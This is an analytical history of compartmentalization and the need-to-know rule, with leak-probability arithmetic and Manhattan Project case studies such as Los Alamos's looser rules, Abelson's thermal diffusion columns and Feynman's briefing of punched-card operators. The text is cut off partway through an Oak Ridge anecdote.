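# Compartmentalization and need-to-know: dividing secret work so that few people see the whole

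## What need-to-know means and what it trades away

Compartmentalization divides secret work and the related information into parts and gives each person access to only some of them. It follows the need-to-know rule, under which people get secret information only if their assigned work requires it, however trusted they are. Armed forces, intelligence services and weapons laboratories have long relied on both, and artificial intelligence companies adopted them in the 2020s.

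Need-to-know limits how much of a secret one disloyal or careless person could give away. It also limits how far people can combine separately held facts and draw a conclusion from all of them. An official who keeps a fact from a possible spy also keeps it from the spy's honest colleagues, who are usually far more numerous. The preamble to the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which laid down a uniform US system for classifying and protecting information, says that the nation's progress depends on the free flow of information, including within the government, but that the national defense requires some information to stay confidential.

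### Clearance, need-to-know and compartment

Clearances and need-to-know apply only after someone has classified a document. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), a history written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the sites of the American nuclear program, separates classification from security. Classification identifies the information that needs protection, and security determines how to protect it. Clearances and need-to-know are part of security.

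A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. History News Network's *The Surprisingly Short History of American Secrecy* traces this set to an order by President Harry Truman in September 1951. A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read any particular file. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the 2009 order, a reader must show eligibility, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. Agencies can waive the need-to-know condition for a few groups, including historical researchers and former presidents.

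The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *need-to-know* repeats the order's definition of the term as a finding within the executive branch that someone must see particular classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government task. The person who wants the information therefore doesn't decide whether they need it, and approval covers only that information, not the subject as a whole.

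A compartment is a body of information with its own list of people allowed to see it. Compartments are separate from classification levels, and material at any level can be put in one.

Ruth, an invented engineer, designs cooling pumps for a navy contractor and holds a Top Secret clearance. She asks for a report on where the navy's submarines patrol. The report is marked Secret, one level below her clearance, and nobody in the security office doubts her loyalty. The office still refuses her, because she can design pumps without knowing the patrol routes and her name is not on the list for that compartment. A navigator with only a Secret clearance may read the same report. If the navy later moves Ruth to a team that matches pumps to the temperature of the water the submarines sail in, she will need the routes, and the official in charge of the compartment can add her name to the list without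 any change to her clearance.

The refusal rests on the official's judgment of what Ruth's job requires, and the official can judge only from what is already known about the job. If water temperature had always affected her pumps and nobody had noticed, the official would have had no reason to offer her the report, and Ruth might not have known it existed. Need-to-know works well for needs that people can state in advance, but badly for those they would discover only by reading.

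### Purpose, technical reasons and other groups' findings

Context is what a worker knows about a task beyond the instructions. An organization can withhold several parts of it, and these are easy to confuse.

Need-to-know can mean withholding the purpose of the work. Ruth's employer could give her a flow rate and a maximum size without mentioning a submarine. The purpose is often the easiest thing for a spy to steal, because it fits in one sentence, and merely knowing that a program exists may be very valuable to a rival. But a worker who does not know the purpose cannot suggest a better way to achieve it or decide whether she wants to take part.

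Need-to-know can keep workers from learning the technical reasons for an instruction. Ruth may know that the pump is for a submarine but be told only to keep the shaft below a certain speed. Only the acoustics group knows that hostile sonar can pick up the noise above that speed. Under deadline pressure, she may assume the limit has some slack. If she changes the bearings, she can't tell whether the old limit is still strict enough. This ignorance is most dangerous when the instruction guards against a hazard the worker cannot see.

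Need-to-know can also keep people from learning what other groups have found. Suppose the materials group has learned that the alloy in Ruth's seals corrodes in warm salt water. If no one tells her, she may build a pump that fails, or spend three months discovering the corrosion herself, even if she knows the pump's purpose and the reason for every instruction.

A manager can grant any of these without the others. He or she can tell a whole workforce the purpose while keeping the technical groups apart, or explain a hazard to people who never learn what they are making. Evidence about one therefore does not carry over to the rest. If workers do better once they know what the work is for, that does not show they would do better still if they could also read every other group's reports.

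### What division buys, in numbers

Suppose a hundred people work on a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking what they know, independently of the others. If everyone knows everything, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance that the whole secret gets out.

If the organization instead divides the secret into ten equal pieces and gives each piece to a different group of ten people, the chance that something leaks is still 63 percent, because the same hundred people are as likely to leak as before. But each leak now exposes less. A given piece escapes if anyone in its group leaks, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The organization therefore loses about a tenth of its secret on average, against 63 percent when everyone knew everything. When anything leaks, the average loss is about one and a half pieces out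 of ten. The chance that all ten escape is below one in ten billion. Division also helps investigators, since a leaked piece narrows the suspects from a hundred people to ten.

Dividing the work keeps people from putting the pieces together. Ten pieces make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and no worker can compare the two pieces in any pair. If two pieces contradict each other, or one answers a question that the other raises, nobody can notice. Before the division, any of the hundred workers could have. Fewer colleagues can discuss their work, too. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, 4,500 are now barred from doing so because the two people work on different pieces.

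Finer division pushes both numbers further, at very different rates.

| Groups | People in each | Chance that some piece escapes | Average share of the secret lost | Pairs of pieces no worker can compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 63% | 39% | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 63% | 18% | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 63% | 10% | 45 |
| 20 | 5 | 63% | 5% | 190 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 1% | 4,950 |

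The first few divisions provide most of the protection. Going from one group to five reduces the average loss by 45 points and separates 10 pairs of groups. Going from ten groups to twenty reduces the loss by about 5 points and raises the number of separated pairs from 45 to 190. These counts slightly overstate the harm of finer division, because pairs of smaller groups are less valuable, but the returns still diminish.

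Organizations usually respond by giving a few people access to every compartment. If five coordinators know everything and leak at the same rate as everyone else, they can again make all 45 comparisons, provided they have the time and expertise. But the chance that the whole secret escapes through them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent, whereas a total loss was practically impossible before. The average share lost rises from just under 10 percent to 14 percent. The trade may well be worthwhile, but it also makes the coordinators obvious targets for a hostile intelligence service to recruit.

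The arithmetic is weakest for recruitment because it assumes that leaks are independent. Real leaks can share a cause, such as a spy who brings in friends from other groups, a grievance that runs through the whole workforce, or a thief who copies the one computer on which all ten groups keep their files. In the extreme case, where there is a 1 percent chance of an event that makes everyone leak at once, the chance that the whole secret escapes is 1 percent whether or not it is divided.

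The pieces in the example are also equally valuable. If one piece, such as the date and place of an attack, carries nearly all of the value, the average loss is still 9.6 percent of the total, but it now reflects a roughly one-in-ten chance of losing almost everything that matters. The value of a piece may also depend on which others the thief has. Division protects better than the table indicates if half a design is unusable, and worse if a thief can work out the missing parts from one piece.

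Two further simplifications affect the estimated drawbacks. The leak rate stays at 1 percent however much people know, although someone who understands what is at stake might guard a secret more carefully or be more tempted to sell it. The calculation also treats all 45 pairs as worth comparing. In most real projects, the great majority of pairs would yield nothing, and a planner who knew which few mattered could allow those comparisons and block the rest. But the planner usually has to set the restrictions before anyone knows which pairs matter.

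### Practice before 1942

This general kind of secrecy is very old. Quist mentions a Mesopotamian tablet from about 1500 BC with a pottery-glaze formula written in code. Histories of compartmentalization often begin with Greek fire, the Byzantine Empire's incendiary weapon, whose exact recipe is now unknown. *Secrecy, technology, and war* (Roland, 2017) traces its role in the empire's defense from 678 to 1204.

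Governments long kept mainly military plans and diplomatic business secret. According to Quist, the classification of weapons technology became widespread only in the 20th century. This change made dividing a secret more useful, but also more harmful to the work. A weapon design may need protection for years, whereas the enemy knows most of an attack plan once the attack has happened. But the specialists who must work on the design learn from one another, which is harder when the work is divided.

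The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classified and Controlled Information* (2008) traces written American secrecy rules to military practice in the First World War era. Quist lists a series of Army and Navy regulations between the wars, starting with the Navy's in 1920 and the Army's in 1921. In March 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt gave the rules presidential authority with an order on vital military installations and equipment.

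Hitler's "Basic Order", also called Fuehrer Order No. 1, was an unusually explicit German statement of need-to-know. The records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, before which American prosecutors tried German officials after the war, preserve a text in four points. No office, official, employee or worker may learn of a secret matter without an absolute official necessity. None may learn more of it, or learn it sooner, than the assignment requires. The last point forbids the thoughtless forwarding of secret papers merely because a general distribution list exists. The timing rule goes beyond the modern American definition, which concerns who may know and what.

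The order's date is less certain than its content. Accounts often place it in January 1940, just after a German aircraft carrying plans for the invasion of the Low Countries crash-landed in Belgium. The tribunal's text is dated 25 September 1941, which may be the date of a reissue. That text comes from a 1947 affidavit by Paul Barnickel, a former Reich prosecutor, who worked from his own shorthand notes. He said the order hung in all German government offices. Oswald Pohl, an SS administrator on trial, described the same rule in his testimony, which supports the order's substance but not its exact wording.

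Defense lawyers submitted the affidavit, presumably because officials who knew only their own part of a matter could plead ignorance of the whole. But in testimony printed directly after the affidavit, Dieter Wisliceny, a subordinate of Adolf Eichmann, assumed that most of the people named on a chart had known of the order to exterminate the Jews, so a posted secrecy rule is poor evidence of what officials knew.

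In the United States, need-to-know came to atomic research after a milder measure, a voluntary limit on publishing. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how refugee physicists proposed in 1939 that scientists stop publishing on uranium fission. Their American colleagues declined at first, but in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them to withhold such papers. This kept results from outsiders but left the scientists free to talk among themselves.

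Compartmentalization of the uranium work began in June 1940, when the government's uranium committee passed to the new National Defense Research Committee, which had modeled its security rules on those of the Army and Navy. Its subcommittees had to classify sensitive material, obtain clearances for all employees and compartmentalize their work strictly. The Office of Scientific Research and Development took over the uranium work in November 1941 and kept most of the arrangement. The National Counterintelligence Center judged this modest system sufficient until the spring of 1942, when the program began contracting with industrial firms and growing toward a workforce of tens of thousands.

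## How the Manhattan Project divided its secret, 1942–1945

The US Army took over the bomb program in the summer of 1942 and set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run it. Leslie Groves, a general in the Army Corps of Engineers, took command that September. The uranium work had been compartmentalized for more than two years by then, but Groves thought the scientists had followed the rules poorly. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from 1965, he recalled "great carelessness." James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the government's wartime research, had borrowed an Army intelligence officer named John Lansdale to look into the laboratory at Berkeley. Lansdale hung around there without saying who he was and learned a great deal by listening. Groves said that Conant and Vannevar Bush, the head of the Office of Scientific Research and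 Development, hoped he would tighten security.

The demand for secrecy also came from above Groves. In March 1942 President Roosevelt authorized the project in a short note to Bush that required "absolute secrecy." The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that project leaders came to read those words as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project.

### Rules for half a million people

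According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Manhattan District's regulations kept the need-to-know rule and also required supervisors to organize employees, as far as possible, into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job. No team could inspect or discuss another's work.

The civilian committees had applied such rules mainly to research, but the Army extended them to almost everything. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no recipient could learn much about the whole. They required equipment makers to manufacture an item in one place and assemble it in another. They also told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily guess what the materials were for.

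The sites were also far apart. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, extracted uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, the other possible bomb material, and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the weapons. Columbia University, Berkeley and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did much of the supporting research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. But the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* says that at Los Alamos the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, authorized scientists' trips once the security office had cleared them.

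Prominent scientists traveled under code names. Oppenheimer traveled as James Oberhelm, and Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory, traveled as A. H. Comas. Los Alamos was called Site Y. Every worker, whether physicist or construction laborer, signed a pledge of silence.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) analyzes a once-secret personnel report that provides the best headcounts. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was so high that the project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that it took roughly half a million people to make the bombs by August 1945. Monthly turnover among construction crews averaged 20 percent at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge.

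The turnover mattered for secrecy because people who quit took what they knew with them. Even if only one in a thousand was likely to talk, half a million people would include 500 talkers, most of whom would have long since left the sites and be hard to watch. Groves could not have made everyone trustworthy, but he could make sure that most of them knew little.

Estimates of how many people knew the purpose are much less reliable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 20 Coolest Facts About the Manhattan Project* (2025) repeats figures from *Life* magazine: a few dozen men who knew the full extent of the project, a few thousand more who knew that it involved atoms, and 100,000 who worked "like moles in the dark." The list dates the *Life* article to before the bombings, when press censorship would have stopped it, and does not explain how anyone was counted. The few dozen can only be people who knew the whole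 program, including the production plants. Far more knew that the goal was a bomb, since the scientists at Los Alamos generally did.

Most other workers knew only what went on at their own site, and usually not what it produced. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Security staff therefore had to persuade people to guard a secret without saying what it was or why it mattered. According to the District's official history, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), the main reasons they gave were patriotism, loyalty to the men at the front, and the argument that less publicity would leave the enemy less informed and more surprised.

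### Groves's reasons

Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." He also claimed that it made the project more efficient by making people "stick to their knitting." He thought the project existed to produce a weapon, and that scientists who wanted to satisfy their curiosity or add to their general knowledge could do so elsewhere.

Groves's claim that compartmentalization made the work more efficient could be true even if there had been no spies. Physicists do get distracted by interesting problems, and reading other groups' reports takes time. But Groves formed this conviction in hindsight, and nobody tested it by comparing how quickly similar laboratories finished with and without narrow assignments.

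Groves worried that an enemy could learn about the project by piecing together small published items. In the passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he says that every intelligence organization works this way. He therefore wanted to keep out of print even harmless facts, including his own name, that might draw attention to the project.

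General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked Groves to take over the collection of foreign intelligence on atomic matters. The Army, the Navy, the FBI, the Treasury and several other agencies were gathering it, and Marshall feared that one of them would overlook a small piece that would have meant a lot to Groves. Groves understood the problem and accepted. He brought facts about the German program together in one office while keeping facts about the American program apart, which made his headquarters one of the few places where anyone could compare them all. Such an arrangement depends on the person at the center keeping up with the information.

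Groves also applied need-to-know to members of Congress and the executive branch, and held that nobody should have access merely because of rank or office. Wellerstein points out that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could cut off the money or force a public debate, whereas the Germans probably could not stop the American project by learning of it.

The project's leaders told a few members of Congress about the work when its costs grew too large to hide in the Army's general budget. They expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year. On 18 February 1944 Bush, Marshall and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and four senators heard a similar briefing in June. Nearly everyone else in Congress voted for the money without knowing its use. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House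 Appropriations Committee, threatened to fight the budget and make public the rumors he had heard. Stimson and a colleague of Engel's dissuaded him by promising that he could see some of the installations, and in May he toured Oak Ridge with four other members. British officials had a similar grievance, because they found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse for telling their ally less.

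### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves at first wanted the weapons laboratory to be a military post staffed by scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit objected. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943), dated 25 February, set out the terms that Groves and Conant settled on. The laboratory would begin as a civilian organization, and the staff would become commissioned officers no earlier than January 1944, when the dangerous large-scale experiments were due to start. Oppenheimer would be responsible for the secrecy of the civilians and their families. In return, he was guaranteed "complete access to the scientific world," though only through Conant.

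Oppenheimer argued that the scientists had to talk freely among themselves, and he conceded that this required tight controls against leaks to the outside. In designing a bomb, each group's work keeps changing what other groups need. A new measurement of how uranium behaves can alter the amount of material the weapon requires, and with it the shape and weight of everything around it.

By June 1943 Oppenheimer had turned this into rules. Staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular items, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with the proper clearance. The library kept a list of who had seen which secret papers. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke.

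Los Alamos kept need-to-know in form but loosened the test. The District's regulations required a person to show that a piece of information was necessary, while at Los Alamos it only had to be useful, and scientists and their immediate superiors usually made that judgment. Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's memo of 21 June 1943 as an attempt at a middle ground between Groves's rule and the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted.

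Oppenheimer also started a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where people could hear results they would not have known to ask for. Groves complained that there was too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale, and they agreed to admit only scientific staff, excluding technicians and other employees. Groves still forbade any discussion of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the Metallurgical Laboratory, or of production schedules. Los Alamos needed the schedules because designers had trouble deciding which problems were urgent without knowing when the uranium would arrive, or how much.

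At Los Alamos, the color of a worker's badge showed how much secret information that person could receive. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, quotes the book's description of the colors. Guards and others with yellow badges could enter the technical areas but could learn nothing classified. Clerks and warehouse workers had blue badges and could see names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries had red badges, which could allow them quite deep knowledge of their own jobs but nothing beyond. Only people with white badges went to the colloquium. The scientists could therefore discuss their work openly with one another, but not with many of the people who worked beside them.

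The scientists gave up privacy in exchange for this freedom. Two fences separated the technical area from the outside world. Until the fall of 1944, residents could leave the immediate vicinity only in an emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their personal mail. Discipline was looser inside the fences, where night patrols picked up about thirty unsecured documents a week.

The colloquium told people what the laboratory as a whole was trying to do and gave them technical results from other groups. Oppenheimer's argument about morale mainly concerns the sense of common purpose, so it would justify a monthly speech about the laboratory's goals, but people need the technical results to solve difficult problems together. Los Alamos had both from early on, so its success cannot show how much either contributed.

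### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, a physicist and associate director of research at Westinghouse, came to Los Alamos in 1943 to help Oppenheimer organize the laboratory but left after about a month. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon* attributes his departure to clashes with Groves and over the laboratory's strict security.

Condon wrote that the security policy had a morbidly depressing effect on him and that he would be more use to the war effort back at Westinghouse. He said the policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back," and he could not accept that "such internal compartmentalization" was proper. He was objecting to barriers inside the project, so his complaint would stand even if keeping outsiders out of Los Alamos was justified.

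The letter is good evidence that the rules drove an able organizer out of the project just as it was setting up its most important laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how the laboratory worked afterwards, because Condon saw only its first weeks. Most of his colleagues stayed, and by early 1944 most people in the project had come to accept compartmentalization as unavoidable.

### What could pass between sites

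Oppenheimer's compromise applied only within the laboratory. Between sites, people exchanged information under written agreements that listed what they could share and how. Anything not listed needed special permission from Groves or the district engineer.

Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew up one of the most important of these agreements in June 1943, to govern exchanges between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory. They would allow an exchange only if it benefited the work at both places. The agreement named the people at each site who could take part and required them to use formal reports, secret letters or visits. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. The agreement excluded information about production reactors, military weapons and the timing of various developments.

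The agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos required that an exchange of information benefit both sides, which is an odd test for a joint project. Read strictly, it would have made Chicago withhold a result that could have saved Los Alamos a month but did nothing for Chicago. The negotiators did say they aimed to keep the exchange as rapid and effective as possible, and people could apply for exceptions.

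Several insiders had early doubts about compartmentalization. In December 1942 Compton suggested letting more responsible people work free of it. Richard Tolman, the physicist who advised Groves, thought the proposed rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. After the rules took effect, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller both worried that Los Alamos had inadequate contact with related work elsewhere. Their doubts are more telling than those of the system's open enemies because these men were trying to make it succeed.

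### The Navy's uranium columns

In one documented case, compartmentalization kept a useful idea from people who needed it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a bomb needs a far higher share. The Manhattan Project was building two huge plants at Oak Ridge to increase that share. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, used magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, pumped uranium gas through a long series of barriers.

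Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, had a much simpler method, liquid thermal diffusion, which he described in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*. Each column had three 48-foot pipes, one inside another. Steam heated the innermost pipe to about 280°C, and water kept the next one near 70°C. A liquid uranium compound filled the very thin gap between them. The lighter uranium collected at the top, where an operator could draw it off.

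Abelson's columns could raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 0.84 percent cheaply and quickly, but reaching 90 percent would have taken years. This limit did not matter to the Navy, which wanted slightly enriched uranium for submarine reactors. For a bomb, the columns were useful only in combination with another process. Uranium at 0.84 percent contains a fifth more uranium-235 than natural uranium, so a plant that processes the same tonnage of it can produce roughly a fifth more bomb material.

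Roosevelt had ordered that the Army run the bomb program and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* reports that Bush and Conant read about Abelson's thermal diffusion work in the summer of 1942 and decided that it would take too long to make a major contribution. A thorough review in early 1943 recommended expanding the work but not substituting it for gaseous diffusion. Abelson remembered that Groves also visited and that the visitors tried to stop the work. The Navy went ahead anyway and began building a larger plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard in January 1944.

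By then both Oak Ridge plants were in trouble. Secrecy limited Abelson's official contact with the Columbia scientists developing gaseous diffusion, so he learned of the difficulties through what he called "a fairly good intelligence system of my own." He arranged for someone traveling to Los Alamos to take a copy of his report. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson's Interview (2002)*, he added that he was told to bring a summary of his project to the balcony of the Warner Theatre in Washington at eight one evening, where a man would approach him and identify himself. The man was William Parsons, a naval officer who worked at Los Alamos.

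Abelson told these stories 22 and 58 years after the event, and they differ on who took the first step. In both accounts, the information reached Los Alamos by a private route. Teller read the report and told Oppenheimer, who wrote to Groves in late April 1944 to suggest using the columns' output as feed for Y-12. Groves had not kept up with the Navy's progress, but he immediately saw the value of the idea. He sent a group to Philadelphia and then ordered a plant at Oak Ridge, known as S-50, with 2,142 columns compared with Abelson's 100. The contractor had ninety days to bring it into operation.

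Groves later explained that slightly enriched uranium from the thermal columns went on to gaseous diffusion, and that the last stage of the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Abelson recalled congressional testimony that S-50 had shortened the war by seven days, at a cost of $25 million. That figure is a secondhand memory, and it applies to the plant as Groves built it in 1944, not to what an earlier start would have saved.

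Compartmentalization was only part of the reason the bomb program passed over thermal diffusion. Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives doubts about feasibility as the main reason and rivalry between the services as a lesser one. The program's leaders had seen Abelson's results more than once, but they had judged the method mainly as a rival to the others, and rejecting it on those terms was reasonable. To see its value as a first step, someone had to know what Abelson's columns could do and what was going wrong at Oak Ridge, and consider the two together. Groves was entitled to know both but had not been following one of them. Abelson made the connection after hearing about Oak Ridge's problems through gossip.

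Asked in 2002 about his contact with the other enrichment plants, Abelson said that he had had practically none, partly because of a deliberate policy against "crosstalk" and partly because he knew what he wanted to do and had no time for chitchat.

### Scientists and everyone else

Nearly all the surviving complaints about compartmentalization come from scientists, who were a small part of the project. Stanley Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) argues that popular histories overemphasize the scientists' performance, especially at Los Alamos. According to Goldberg, Groves understood that their work was crucial but only one of many critical components.

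By Wellerstein's reading of the personnel report, Los Alamos employed at most a couple of thousand people, under 2 percent of the project's peak workforce. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*, more than 80 percent of the money went into building and running the plants that made the bomb material. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's physical plant, payroll and labor force with those of the American automobile industry.

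The rule probably did little harm to the work of most of this workforce. A carpenter at Hanford could build a barracks just as well without knowing about plutonium, and telling him would have added to the risk of a leak for almost no gain. Groves and Condon could both have been right, because Groves was responsible for tens of thousands of such workers when he said that narrow assignments kept people at their work, while Condon was thinking of a few hundred physicists.

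But a headcount doesn't measure how much the scientists' difficulties mattered, because a fact missing from one laboratory could hold up a plant that employed thousands. A single report from Abelson led to the building of S-50. The scientists' complaints also leave out any burden the rules placed on industry, which the physicists at Los Alamos had little reason to notice. Making a part in one town and assembling it in another takes extra shipping and checking, and a plant that divides its orders among many suppliers has more suppliers to manage.

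## What happened when Manhattan Project workers were told more

The Army occasionally told workers more than its own rules allowed. The two best-known cases come from *Los Alamos From Below*, a humorous talk by Richard Feynman, who arrived at Los Alamos as a young physicist in 1943. The talk was printed in 1976, about thirty years after the events. In it, Feynman describes how soldiers who ran calculating machines learned what their calculations were for, and how engineers at Oak Ridge learned why enriched uranium is dangerous in water.

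### The soldiers and the punched cards

Los Alamos had to predict how its plutonium bomb would behave long before it had enough plutonium to test one. The design used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it could sustain a chain reaction. Nobody could solve the equations for the shock wave exactly, so the staff calculated the values for one instant, used those to calculate the next, and so on. In April 1944 the laboratory installed IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounting, to take over this work from people with desk calculators.

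Each problem was a deck of cards holding the numbers for successive points in the material. Operators carried the deck through about a dozen steps on machines that added or multiplied the numbers, sorted the cards, or punched new ones. Each trip around the room moved the simulated explosion forward by a small interval of time.

Most of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit of recruits with technical backgrounds. Feynman recalled that the Army put them in barracks and told them nothing. They punched numbers they did not understand, and the group had finished three problems in nine months when he took over. He decided they had to know what they were doing, so Oppenheimer got special permission from the security office for Feynman to give a lecture. The soldiers learned that their work was part of the war effort and how to interpret their results. A higher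 pressure, for instance, meant that the bomb would release more energy.

According to Feynman, being told more transformed the group. The soldiers worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used. They finished nine problems in three months, compared with one every three months before. Feynman rounded this ninefold increase up to "nearly ten times as fast." This happened at Los Alamos, though retellings sometimes place it at Oak Ridge, perhaps because Feynman told an Oak Ridge story in the same talk.

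### How large the increase was

Two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory later published counts of the problems. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, finds that the group had been completing less than one a month, then completed 12 from April to July 1945. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts 8 problems finished by the end of 1944 and 17 in 1945.

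Archer and Feynman agree that the group later finished three problems a month, but they disagree about its earlier rate. Feynman remembered three problems in nine months, which matches the time between the machines' arrival in April 1944 and January 1945, when he began to oversee the work. Lewis counts eight problems for that period. Together with Archer's figure of less than one a month, Lewis's count means the group finished between eight and eleven problems in its first twelve months. Its monthly output then rose to between three and four and a half times the old rate.

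Feynman's talk also contains a lower figure for the later rate. Shortly before the bomb test of July 1945, his colleague Robert Christy told him that the group was completing nearly two problems a month, and Feynman did not dispute it. That would be a sixfold increase from Feynman's own starting point, but little more than double Lewis's count for 1944.

Output did rise, then, but probably by a third to a half as much as Feynman remembered.

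### What else changed

Archer's history also dates several other changes that could have speeded up the work.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 1944 | The machines arrive, and operators with no punched-card experience begin to learn them |
| November 1944 | The group starts using faster multipliers |
| January 1945 | Stanley Frankel, who had helped set up the operation, moves to another group, and Feynman takes over from him |
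| March 1945 | The group finishes no problems |
| Probably April 1945 | Feynman briefs the operators |
| April 1945 | The mathematician Richard Hamming joins to help with programming, and Feynman becomes acting group leader while Eldred Nelson is in the hospital |
| April to July 1945 | The group finishes 12 problems, running up to three at a time |

The original multipliers could multiply only two numbers at a time and could not divide, so operators divided by matching each card against a deck of reciprocals and then multiplying. Three of the new machines could multiply three numbers, and two of those could also divide, which removed many manual steps.

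Frankel's departure may have mattered as much. Although Frankel had known the purpose of the work from the start, Feynman said that he caught "the computer disease," a delight in finding out what the machines could do. He spent his time making one of them print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, while the real work slowed down. Lewis adds that Frankel reportedly got on badly with the soldiers, whereas Feynman got on well with them.

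The new multipliers and the change of supervisor both came months before the surge. If either had been enough, output should have risen during the winter, and the lack of any completed simulations in March suggests that something else was needed. But the timing is weaker evidence for the briefing than it looks, because Archer seems to have inferred the briefing's date partly from the output. He says it was "probably in April 1945 after no simulations were completed in March," though a preprint of the same article put it in March. If he chose the date to fit the slump, it cannot show that the briefing ended the slump. A group that finishes nothing one month will also usually do better the next, especially when, as here, each problem takes weeks and some are probably half done.

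The biggest change was in how the group used the machines. At first it ran one deck of cards at a time, so most of the machines stood idle while one worked. The operators then began moving two or three problems through the machines at once, each on cards of a different color. If there is enough idle time to fill, running three decks can triple output without anyone working faster. This scheme alone could account for roughly the whole increase from just under one problem a month to three.

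The colored cards are an alternative explanation to the briefing only if the group would have adopted them without it. By Lewis's account, the soldiers devised the scheme after the briefing, so the briefing may have caused most of the increase by prompting the idea. However, both modern histories rely heavily on recollections for this part. Archer cites a volume of wartime reminiscences for the briefing, and Lewis presents the link between the briefing and the faster work as Feynman's argument. The problem counts are therefore a much better check on Feynman's figures for the speedup than on his explanation of it.

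The scheme also did not obviously require knowing about a bomb. Anyone who watched the machines stand idle could have thought of a second deck, and a supervisor who listened to the soldiers might have heard the idea without telling them any secrets. At least one soldier in the group had made a valuable suggestion nearly a year before the probable date of the briefing. In May 1944, John Johnston, a drafted IBM technician, proposed the faster multipliers, which he knew about because he had seen a prototype at IBM.

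A later episode is better evidence that the operators needed to understand their work. Christy wanted results for the final bomb design within about a month. Feynman first told him this was impossible, because running decks in parallel did not shorten any single problem. The group then put all other problems aside. Feynman was away for three days after his wife died. When he came back, cards of several colors were going around and the men shouted at him to get out.

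The operators had worked out how to correct an error without stopping. A mistake on one card affected only the neighboring cards on the next cycle and spread slowly from there. They left the main deck of about fifty cards running and sent a small deck of about ten around faster to recalculate the damaged part. When the small deck caught up, they substituted the corrected cards, and they met the deadline.

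Operators could trust that shortcut only if they knew which numbers depended on which others. Feynman's lecture gave the soldiers some understanding of the calculation and a reason to care about the deadline, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed. A lecture on the shock wave that never mentioned a weapon might have been enough for them to correct errors, but perhaps not to motivate them to work nights.

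Los Alamos also had a group of about 25 people who calculated by hand, roughly half from the Women's Army Corps. According to Lewis, nobody gave them a similar briefing. Their output cannot be compared with the machine group's because they worked on many different kinds of problems, but they showed that uninformed people could do narrow tasks very quickly. In a trial in March 1944, each person performed a single operation and passed the result on, and together they reached the speed predicted for the IBM machines. When Feynman later raced them against the real machines, they kept up for about two days before they tired.

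### The green water at Oak Ridge

Chemists at the Oak Ridge plant lacked technical context. They were having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos had not helped. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting the plant himself. The Army objected because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place, but it eventually allowed the visit.

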